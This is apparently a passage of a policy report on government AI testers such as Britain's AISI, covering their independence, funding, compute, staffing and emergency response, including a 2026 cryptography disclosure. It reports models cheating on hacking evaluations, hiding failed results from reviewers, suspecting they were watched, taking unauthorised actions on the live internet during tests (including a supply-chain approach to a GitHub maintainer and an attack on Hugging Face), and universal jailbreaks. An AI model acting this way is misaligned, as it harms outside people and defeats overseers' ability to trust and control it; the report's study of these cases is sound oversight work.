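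AISI does much better than CAISI on publication. Rost rates its accountability as adequate, citing its published evaluations, its report on trends in frontier AI and its free testing software. He gives it his lowest rating, "failing", for its power to correct or stop a dangerous system. These ratings are one person's judgement, and he says others could disagree about the borderline ones. No law requires AISI to publish its reports, so British ministers could stop them much as the Trump administration did.

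### What £200 million in credits might buy

The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced in October 2026, will depend on developers more directly. It will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's half consists of computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic's half consists of model credits, access and technical support.

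Up to two-thirds of the lab's starting resources will therefore come from two companies, none of it in cash. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) noted that the announcement didn't name a director, site or start date, or say how long the public money would last. The lab will be an independent non-profit, but it can't pay its biologists with credits. The credits may also cost the donors much less than their face value. If a company spends 40p to provide £1 of credit, for example, a £100 million gift costs it £40 million.

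Whether the credits affect the lab's independence depends on how it uses them. If it uses a donated model to look for new viruses in sewage, it has no reason to favor the donor. It may still become dependent, because software built around one company's model can be expensive to move to another when the credits run out. The lab would have a direct conflict of interest if it studied whether the donors' models help people make pathogens, and its research is supposed to cover biological risks that advances in AI make possible.

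The simplest answer is to leave tests of the donors' models to AISI, which the taxpayer funds. Free access for those tests differs from a gift because nobody can test a closed model without access to it. For the rest of the lab's work, the companies could commit the credits irrevocably for several years and let the government decide how to use them. Payment through a central pool helped make Gujarat's auditors more truthful. Nvidia's offer of $250 million in computing power for British AI safety research is less restrictive in one respect, because general computing power can run any open-weight model, while model credits only buy the donor's products.

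### Six safeguards

Governments have used several devices to protect awkward public bodies, and their record is mixed.

A statute for an AI tester should allow it to start an evaluation on its own initiative. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official economic forecasts, and a 2011 Act of Parliament gives it discretion over how it does its work. In September 2022 ministers couldn't change its forecast, but they could announce large tax cuts without asking for one. Parliament closed that gap in 2024 by letting the office assess major measures without being asked.

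A fixed term would do little to protect the director of a government tester unless the law also limits the reasons for dismissal and the courts enforce that limit. Members of the board that oversees the US National Science Foundation serve six-year terms. CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* reports, citing one of the dismissed members, that the administration dismissed all 22 of them in 2026. President Trump also fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a position with a four-year term, in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report.

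**A duty to publish.** US law requires the government to inform the public about how well cars protect people, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. In a study from the 1990s, the agency found that in head-on collisions between cars of similar weight, drivers of cars with good scores were 20% to 25% less likely to die than drivers of cars with poor ones. This shows that the scores reflected real differences in safety, but not how many lives publishing them saved. An AI tester with the same duty would need exceptions for dangerous details, and somebody other than the minister should decide when they apply.

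**Funding by levy.** Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992. The typical time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, according to the GAO. But every five years, when the fees come up for renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. A levy can protect a tester from budget cuts and still give the companies that pay it influence over how the tester works. Lawmakers could avoid some of that influence by setting the amount themselves.

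**Legal rights of access.** The International Atomic Energy Agency has treaty rights to inspect nuclear sites. Rost rates its accountability as strong because inspectors can measure physical quantities such as uranium enrichment. But a state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. Stronger inspection rights are optional, and the agency's board found Iran in breach only years after the violations. Access also gives an AI tester less certainty than it gives a nuclear inspector, because a test that doesn't find an ability in a model can't prove that the model lacks it.

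**Oversight by a legislature.** The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress rather than the president. In May 2025 it found that the Transportation Department had unlawfully withheld money for electric-car chargers. An office inside that department would probably have found it harder to say so. Two months later a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget by about half, although Congress didn't adopt the cut. Working for a legislature protects a body from ministers, but legislators can still threaten its budget.

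The table applies each safeguard to what happened in 2026. The answers are judgements about events that could have gone differently.

| Safeguard | Would it have helped CAISSI? | Would it have helped AISI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founding statute | Partly: it could have barred informal reporting to the White House | Partly: changing its remit would have needed a vote |
| Fixed term | Perhaps, if courts had upheld Burns's right to the job | No: ministers didn't dismiss its director |
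| Duty to publish | Yes: the halt in reports would probably have been illegal | Yes: it could have had to report the missing model at once |
| Levy | Little: money wasn't the main dispute | Little: the money is already public |
| Legal access | Little: developers weren't refusing it models | Partly: Anthropic would have faced British law on one side and Washington on the other |
| Parliamentary oversight | Yes: Congress would have received the reports directly | Partly: MPs would have learned of the problem sooner but couldn't have restored access |

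A duty to publish best protects a government tester's independence and is one of the cheapest safeguards. It could start with facts that wouldn't help an attacker: which models the tester requested, which it received, how long it had to test them, and whether any finding remained unresolved at release. A legal right of access matters more if developers themselves begin to refuse access, which hasn't been the main problem in either country so far.

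New legislation could take years. Until then, a minister could sign a public agreement that lets the director decide what to publish after a security check. A later minister could cancel the agreement, but Parliament and the press would at least know about it.

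## Whether a government tester can keep up, and at what cost

An independent tester isn't much use if its tests are too easy for the latest models or it only confirms what developers have already published. AISI has the longest public record. It has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, but for the first two years it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

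### What AISI found that developers hadn't published

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compiled two years of results. The institute usually ran each task ten times per model, and in biology and chemistry it compared the scores with those of human experts. For example, it wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates scored 38%. Models passed that score in early 2024, and by 2025 the best one scored about 60% higher, or roughly 61% correct.

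Other abilities grew quickly too. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every eight months.

Developers publish similar figures about their own models. AISI can add to these figures because it tests competing companies' models on the same private questions, sometimes before release.

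AISI also tested how much models help people without scientific training. One group wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus with a frontier model's help, and another used only the internet. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times higher with the model (2.8 to 7.9, a 95% confidence interval if AISI followed the usual convention). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have. Someone with workable instructions could still fail at the experiment. AISI said that novices had also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it gave no figures.

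Results on safeguards are harder to get from any one company. In every system it tested, AISI found a "universal jailbreak", meaning one that works across many harmful requests. This took an expert 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Basic methods still worked on other recent models, so the improvement depended on the company. More capable models weren't reliably safer either. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

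The report is useful to a minister who wants to know whether the industry's safeguards are improving, but less useful to a hospital choosing between two models, because it doesn't name the models or companies.

In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target gets from somebody else. OpenAI wrote in its own safety overview that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings can be true, since a model can break fewer rules in total and still break one kind of rule more often. But a reader who had only OpenAI's overview would have missed the increase in supply-chain attacks.

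The institute also reported in July that it found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that cheats can get a high score without having the skill being tested. The institute has also attacked the internal monitors that AI companies use to catch misbehaving models, which is hard for an outsider to do without the companies' cooperation.

The developers may have found the same problems privately. The vulnerabilities that AISI found in GPT-5 before its release are better evidence that a public tester can find problems a developer has missed, because OpenAI then fixed them. The later results mainly show that a public tester can publish comparisons and unwelcome details that companies have little reason to publish.

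### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two kinds of test behind its estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. One was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which each model attempted ten times. AISI thought a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack.

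| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated network attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

DeepSeek's model was therefore more than seven months behind on the long attack, so the headline range slightly understates its lag. AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. The simulations also had no defenders. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly better than they looked.

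The American centre, CAISI, got a similar answer in a broader test. It judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put the same model only 3.4 months behind on an index of public benchmarks. AISI suggested in its trends report that open-weight developers may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or that their models may struggle more with long tasks. If the first explanation is right, governments have a good reason to keep private tests.

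The gap is how long defenders have before a new hacking ability becomes available without safeguards. For most of 2025, AISI had measured it at 6 to 10 months. It may widen again, because AISI compared these models with closed ones released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. A joint British and American test later found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American models.

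AISI can continue this work even when it loses early access to closed models, as it did in September.

### Staff, pay and turnover

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and said it was growing quickly. That is close to the earlier estimate of 96 full-time testers to test two dozen models a year, but many of AISI's scientists do research instead of testing new models.

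The UK's AI Security Institute can't match the leading companies' pay for all its technical staff. Paying 100 of them £500,000 each, which a senior researcher can earn at a large AI company, would use £50 million, or most of its annual budget, before any spending on policy staff, grants or computers. It can offer other things. Its testers see unreleased models from several companies, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

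There are no good public figures on how many testers leave AISI each year. Turnover matters because recruits need time to learn the institute's tools and secret tests. If a third of a 100-person team left every year and each replacement took six months to become useful, the team would lose about 17 person-years of work annually. If a tenth left, it would lose five. Reducing turnover by that much would be equivalent to adding about 12 testers, which might justify higher pay for the people most likely to leave. AISI could publish its turnover without helping an attacker, and Parliament would then have an early warning if the institute were losing its experts.

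### How much time a good test takes

In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave a model for hacking tasks. The model's success rate on the practice set rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best setup needed only about 13% as much text processing as a basic one to succeed on a quarter of the tasks.

Some developers allow less than two weeks for the whole evaluation. AISI says it often can't fine-tune models and doesn't always build special tools for them or let them run for as long as would help. Its scores may therefore be too low. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that letting an agent use more computing power changes both its measured ability and how fast the leading models seem to improve.

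Better safeguards will also make testing slower. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours was roughly fortyfold, and another rise of that size would mean 280 hours, or seven working weeks for one expert, which is more than most testers get before a release. Automation could offset some of the added time. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method that found universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, and it has since released software that stops a test once the result is precise enough.

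The number of models is growing too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations by the end of 2028. The earlier staffing estimate assumed that testing one model for four threats takes 48 person-months. At that rate, testing them all would take 412 to 1,224 person-years. No government is likely to pay for that, and many of the models will be well behind the frontier when they are released. A public tester will have to use short automated tests to decide which models to examine more closely.

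### What governments spend

The US centre's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News. Britain's science department gave AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, a 9% cut before inflation (DSIT, 2025). According to a footnote, the money was meant "to maintain current operations", even though the institute's own tests showed that models were improving very quickly.

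The government changed course after the summer's hacking incidents. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, which the chancellor, John Healey, included in his Budget on 28 October (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

The period the money covers is unclear. If the institute receives it in equal parts over the three financial years to 2029/30, its annual budget will rise to £100 million. If it receives everything in one year, its budget will rise to £180 million and then fall back to £60 million. Temporary funding can pay for a secure building but is poorly suited to paying permanent staff.

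These budgets buy different things. A government may want to test models through developers' interfaces, run models on its own secure computers, or train a near-frontier model.

### Testing through developers' interfaces

Most of the cost of this kind of testing is paying people. A run of 100 million tokens (word fragments) on the network simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten runs would cost about $850. AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, use at most 875 million tokens, which would cost up to about $740 at the same price per token.

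Raising every limit tenfold would bring the total computing cost to about $16,000. If each tester cost £10,000 a month including overheads, 48 person-months of expert work would cost £480,000, or about $640,000. Newer models may cost far more per token, but the computing cost would have to rise about fortyfold from $16,000 to match the staff cost.

On these assumptions, the 96 testers would cost £11.5 million a year. Adding managers, engineers and people to write new tests might double that cost. AISI's £60 million covers such a team and leaves money for research. The US centre's $10 million would pay for full tests of about 15 models a year if the centre spent it on nothing else. American salaries tend to be higher, so the number is probably lower. The centre can still do good work on a few threats, but it would struggle to test every frontier model in depth.

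A team like this falls behind when its tests become too easy. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI wrote that models still struggled with long, realistic attacks. By spring 2026, two models had completed one of its multi-step simulations. AISI could still measure the newer models because it kept building harder tests. If it had stopped for a year to save money, ministers would have learned little from many of its scores except that the models had passed.

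### Secure compute

A government that runs a model on its own computers has white-box access and can repeat a test months later. For open-weight models this is fairly cheap. Renting 512 chips, the upper figure in the Federation of American Scientists' memo, would cost $9–18 million a year at $2 to $4 per chip per hour. Cloud companies have charged roughly that much for chips of this class in recent years, though prices vary a lot by contract.

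Britain already has more than enough raw computing capacity. Isambard-AI, its public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 chips, so 512 would be less than a tenth of the total. The AI Security Institute says it has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. The government also plans to expand its research computing for AI twentyfold, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

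Holding a closed model's weights securely is much more expensive, and a supercomputer that university scientists share isn't suitable. Britain's extra £120 million is worth $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even if AISI spent all of it on a secure centre, it would only just reach the American memo's range of $155–275 million.

The computers also have to contain dangerous models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's hacking tests began acting against real people and organisations. In 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 cases in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on the software site GitHub and approached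 the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm. The other model involved was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

AISI had some warning. In April it reported that an agent inside its test platform had identified the institute and one of its operators by name, despite measures to prevent this. In October it described security changes to its tests and said more work remained. Better isolation seems a more urgent use of new money than a large stock of chips, because a tester that studies hacking agents needs isolation even if it never holds a closed model's weights.

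It's also unclear how much looking inside the model would help. AISI tried software that searches a model's internal activity for signs that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test. The software worked well on small models at every level of difficulty, but it was less accurate on a larger model that was using tools to do a more complicated task. Researchers may find better methods, and they need access to models' internals to develop them. But a government could start with open-weight models and supervised sessions at developers' offices, then build a secure facility for closed weights later if the results justified it.

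### Training a near-frontier model

A government could go further and train a model close to the best in the world. The time this takes depends on the number of arithmetic operations, the number of chips, the speed of each chip, and utilisation, which is the share of that speed a real training run achieves:

time = operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

Take a run of 10²⁶ operations on a machine like Isambard-AI, with chips that can each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a utilisation of 40%:

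10²⁶ ÷ (5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 531 days

That is about 69 million chip-hours. The table gives the same sum for smaller runs, with rent at $2 to $4 per chip-hour.

| Operations | Days on 5,448 chips | Chip-hours | Rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | 5.3 | 0.7 million | $1.4–2.8 million |
| 10²⁵ | 53 | 6.9 million | $14–28 million |
| 10²⁶ | 531 | 69 million | $139–278 million |

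Nobody is likely to train a model for 531 days. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs of more than a year are unlikely under current conditions. To finish in 90 days, the government would need about 32,000 chips like Isambard-AI's. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, according to the Indian news site Mathrubhumi, which cited Fortune. If those chips were only as fast as Isambard-AI's, they could do 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The planned supercomputer in Edinburgh will cost up to £750 million, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and is meant to be open to scientists at every British university.

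The rent excludes what a developer spends on failed runs, small experiments to choose a design, data, and skilled researchers. Epoch AI also notes that initial training used to account for 90–99% of the total operations, but developers now rely heavily on later training in reasoning, on data that other models generate, and on distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers. A state would have to pay for much of this again with each new model.

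The sum could also be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had usually been too high. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would take 265 days on Isambard-AI.

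But Kaplan also attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, and a new government team wouldn't have Anthropic's. If the team needed four times as many operations to get the same result, the half-size run would require 2 × 10²⁶ operations and take almost three years. A low cost for Anthropic therefore doesn't mean a government could train an equally good model for the same price.

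### How fast each option falls behind

A state-trained model would become outdated soonest. Suppose a government began the 531-day run in December 2026 and managed to match the best methods of that month. It would finish in May 2028. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind on the relevant abilities, anyone could download an equally good model between April and July 2027. The government would have spent at least $139 million to get its own 10 to 13 months later. A much bigger machine would shorten the delay, but only if the government kept buying chips and training new models.

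A government doesn't need to train a large model of its own to test companies' models. It couldn't find the flaws in a company's safeguards by testing its own model, which wouldn't have them. Training a model would teach officials much about how developers work, but AISI has got much of that knowledge by hiring people from the developers. Scientists can also learn about training from small models, and Isambard-AI could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in less than a week. AISI has already studied whether removing dangerous data before training makes protein models safer, and found that it does, though later fine-tuning may undo the benefit. Apart from testing, a government may want its own model so that it doesn't have to depend on foreign companies.

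Secure computers stay useful for longer, because three-year-old chips can still run many new models, though they run them more slowly or more of them may be needed. An interface team's people and tests need renewing most often, because a new model can make a hard test easy within months. AISI's record suggests that a government can keep up with what models can do if it pays for that work every year. It is less clear that AISI, or anyone else, is keeping up with models that cheat or act outside their instructions. If the new money does raise the institute's budget by £40 million a year, it would be better spent on testers who work on those problems and a safer place to run the tests than on a national frontier model.

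## What a government needs in an AI emergency

The testers and isolated computers a government pays for in a normal year would also be useful in an emergency, but they wouldn't be enough. Routine testing starts when a developer hands over a model, while an emergency might start with a call from a hospital whose computers have stopped working, before anyone knows that AI is involved.

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) use "emergency" for roughly two kinds of catastrophe: someone builds a weapon of mass destruction with a model's help, or an AI system escapes control and gathers resources for itself. They expect such an event to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. That definition helps governments decide which disasters to prevent, but officials who waited for that much harm would respond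 far too late.

A more practical definition of an AI emergency is a situation in which an AI system has done serious harm, or soon could, and the usual procedures are too slow to contain the harm. This covers dangerous knowledge as well as attacks. If a model finds a way to break the encryption that banks use, the government has an emergency even if no criminal knows about it yet.

### The six steps of a response

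Take an AI agent that is breaking into hospital networks from rented servers and copying itself as it goes. The government first has to learn of it. The hospitals, the model's developer or the company that rents out the servers could raise the alarm, but they may call late, or call the wrong office, unless a law tells them what to do. Zhang and colleagues describe the deadlines that some existing rules set for AI developers:

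| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

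Software can spread far even in 24 hours. If the agent controlled 10 servers and doubled that number every six hours, it would control 160 after one day, 2,560 after two and about 41,000 after three, unless it ran out of machines it could break into.

The government also needs to hear from victims, who may notice an attack first. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The bill does not cover government departments. Ministers promised to review whether it should cover public services after a cyberattack in November on the Department for Work and Pensions, which the prime minister said was carried out with the help of AI tools. The reporting duty, and a phone line with officials to answer it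 day and night, must be in place before an emergency.

Next, someone has to confirm that an AI agent is responsible, identify the model it uses and check whether the agent is still active. Security companies can supply investigators quickly, especially if the government has signed a contract in advance, and allied institutes can lend specialists. Evidence is harder to get at this stage, because the developer of a closed model holds the best record of what the agent did and may not have kept all of it. Rules on keeping records and handing them over therefore need to be in place before an emergency. The government's own testers can also help, since they may have seen how the same model behaved before release.

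A government can judge an incident's severity faster if everyone has agreed on a scale beforehand. Chinese guidelines for generative AI services sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. A good scale for AI would measure both the amount of harm and how fast it is growing, because an infection on ten servers that doubles in size every six hours is more worrying than one on a thousand servers that has stopped spreading. Doctors and network engineers can advise at the time on what the attack is doing to patients, but a named official needs the authority to declare an emergency.

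Governments usually can't contain an AI incident by themselves. The developer can cut off access to a closed model, the server company can shut down machines, and affected hospitals can disconnect their systems. Officials need to know whom to call at each company, and they need the legal power to order a shutdown if one refuses. Governments can also hire people to clean up infected computers. The power to withdraw a model from sale, which the European Commission has, does little about copies already running on other people's machines, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

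The government must also warn the people at risk. Hospitals need instructions they can follow immediately, and patients need to know whether to come in. Officials must decide in advance who approves a warning, because a test result can't protect people if the organisation that receives it doesn't pass it on, as Walkerton showed. A few people at hospitals, banks and power companies also need security clearances so that officials can share information with them that they can't make public. Broadcasters and technology companies can help spread the warning.

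Learning from the incident is the easiest step to contract out, since outside reviewers are less likely to excuse the people who ran the response. The reviewers still need complete records, and the government needs someone whose job is to carry out their recommendations.

### The agents that left their tests

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 tested several of these steps. Benifei complained that the EU found out from a company blog post, which suggests that nobody had notified it beforehand. Anthropic and Google also disclosed break-ins by their own models. Governments seem to have learned of these incidents mostly from the developers, so they can't be sure how many others the developers missed or didn't disclose.

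The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is good evidence that a government could hire outside experts, since people with the right skills worked outside both government and OpenAI. But those experts would have faced the same limits on access and the same gaps in the record unless the government also had a right to access the model and had required OpenAI to keep its logs.

AISI published an account of its own accident that month. Its agents ran on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so other testers could see that the problem wasn't limited to one developer's set-up. When a public body causes an accident like this, the government should bring in investigators from outside the team that ran the test.

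The European Commission has been slow by the standards of an emergency. Its enforcement powers began only after the break-in, and more than four months after the attack it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. A careful inquiry is a reasonable way to establish responsibility, since it may end in a large fine and the companies have a right to answer. But the EU would need something much faster to help stop an attack in progress.

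The dispute over whether the AI Act covers models still under test also matters for the first step, because a company that thinks the law doesn't apply to its internal tests may not report an accident in one of them. A reporting duty for emergencies should therefore depend on harm or danger to outsiders, whether or not the model is on sale.

Telling governments earlier might not have reduced the damage at Hugging Face, where the urgent job was for OpenAI to stop its agents. But with earlier notice, officials could have warned similar platforms and asked every developer, and AISI, to check that their own tests were isolated.

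### The weaknesses in cryptography

Another kind of emergency involved the cryptography that keeps internet messages and payments secret and proves who sent them. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The US government was already dealing with the problem months before most people heard about it. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software update to a single product can remove them.

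The two companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these newer standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

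The reports went to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, and to the government's AI testing centre. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private conversations had been going on since the summer. He says the companies thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they hadn't done so.

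The NSA could do several things that a government without its own cryptographers couldn't. It could assess a secret mathematical finding without showing it to a contractor. It had also spent months running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). On 2 December the NSA warned the public and told organisations what to do, sooner than the companies had expected. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models aggressively and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Outsiders can't check his judgement because the NSA keeps its test results secret.

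This is the clearest case in 2026 for keeping experts in government, because nobody can recruit and clear a team of code-breakers in the week that a company reports a flaw. It is weaker evidence for a separate AI institute, since the experts worked at an intelligence agency that existed long before frontier models. The government also still depended on the companies, which, as far as the public knows, found these weaknesses and reported them without being legally required to.

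The NSA's attempt at containment is more controversial. The New York Times reported that the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with it. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a later Reuters story carried by Geo News, said that Google had paused too, in November, and that Anthropic had held off since October. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company complied, and the joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

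Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering three further measures: security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limits on commercial models' ability to find weaknesses, and a first look for the NSA at important findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking research.

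The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The timing partly supports his argument. One source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the 90 days also applied to cryptography, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead. AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking suggests the lead may be longer, but it didn't cover mathematical research.

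A short pause can still be sensible if the government uses it to warn people and start replacing weak systems, but a long one also stops friendly researchers from finding the next weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI argued in their statement that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

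The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers Americans may help it read foreign messages. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, quotes Soghoian as saying that nobody knows whether it is "the sword or the shield calling the shots". Showing the findings to the NSA alone first would make this conflict worse. The government could reduce the problem by giving the same findings at the same time to NIST, which sets the standards and doesn't spy.

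### A warning that didn't name the danger

On 2 December the government published two descriptions of the threat. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In another statement, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true, because a flaw can be serious in the long run and harmless in the short term. But a bank deciding whether to call in its engineers that night needed to know whether the danger was immediate.

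Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the disclosure as messy and confusing. Anthropic had just published separate theoretical work on two of the post-quantum algorithms, and people confused that work with the secret findings. Neither the companies nor the government named the standards that the secret findings affected, so people online began to fear that criminals might soon be able to break into banks and much of the internet. Wheatley reports that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value.

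Naming the weak standards might have told attackers where to look, but the government could probably have calmed people by saying what was safe. Faisal reports that two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that the findings didn't compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites, online banking and email. If that is right, an official statement saying so on 2 December would have helped attackers little, only by ruling out one target. That is a real drawback, but perhaps a small one compared with a panic.

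The practical advice was better than the description of the threat, because organisations could start moving to the post-quantum standards without knowing anything about the flaw. The day after the warning, eight large technology companies backed it, and one of them, Cloudflare, said it would move all its products and internal systems by 2027. A government can get this kind of help quickly if companies trust the warning.

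### AISI's letter to the prime minister

An emergency body also has to warn ministers about dangers that haven't yet produced an incident. On 29 November, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, did this in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a statement that the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". The directors believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain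 highly uncertain".

They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The letter warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was already under way. If that is right, a government that waits for an incident report may act too late, so it needs to track what is happening inside the companies.

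*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the letter's figures. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

Both figures come from the companies. The first depends on what Anthropic means by "led", and the second measures what the agents' work costs rather than what it achieves. AISI can test a finished model, but it can't independently measure how much of a company's research AI does. A public body meant to give early warning of self-improvement would need regular access to that information, with the same definition for every developer.

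According to Faisal, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers and missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed. In 85% of runs, the model suspected that someone was examining it. These results matter to the letter's argument because companies that use AI to build AI may also use it to check the work.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, acted on the letter within a day. He asked AISI to publish it and quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee. He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also called for countries to agree, during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, on a "Manchester Compact" covering human control, transparency, independent checks and preventing misuse. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

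The letter shows that AISI has influence, but not that its advice was right. Some of what Burnham announced may already have been in preparation, since he had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. Whether the warning was justified depends on evidence still to come, such as whether the time between major advances keeps shrinking and whether testers can still detect when a model is hiding something. In the meantime, publication at least lets other scientists challenge the reasoning, which they can't do with the NSA's private assessments.

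### How ready governments are

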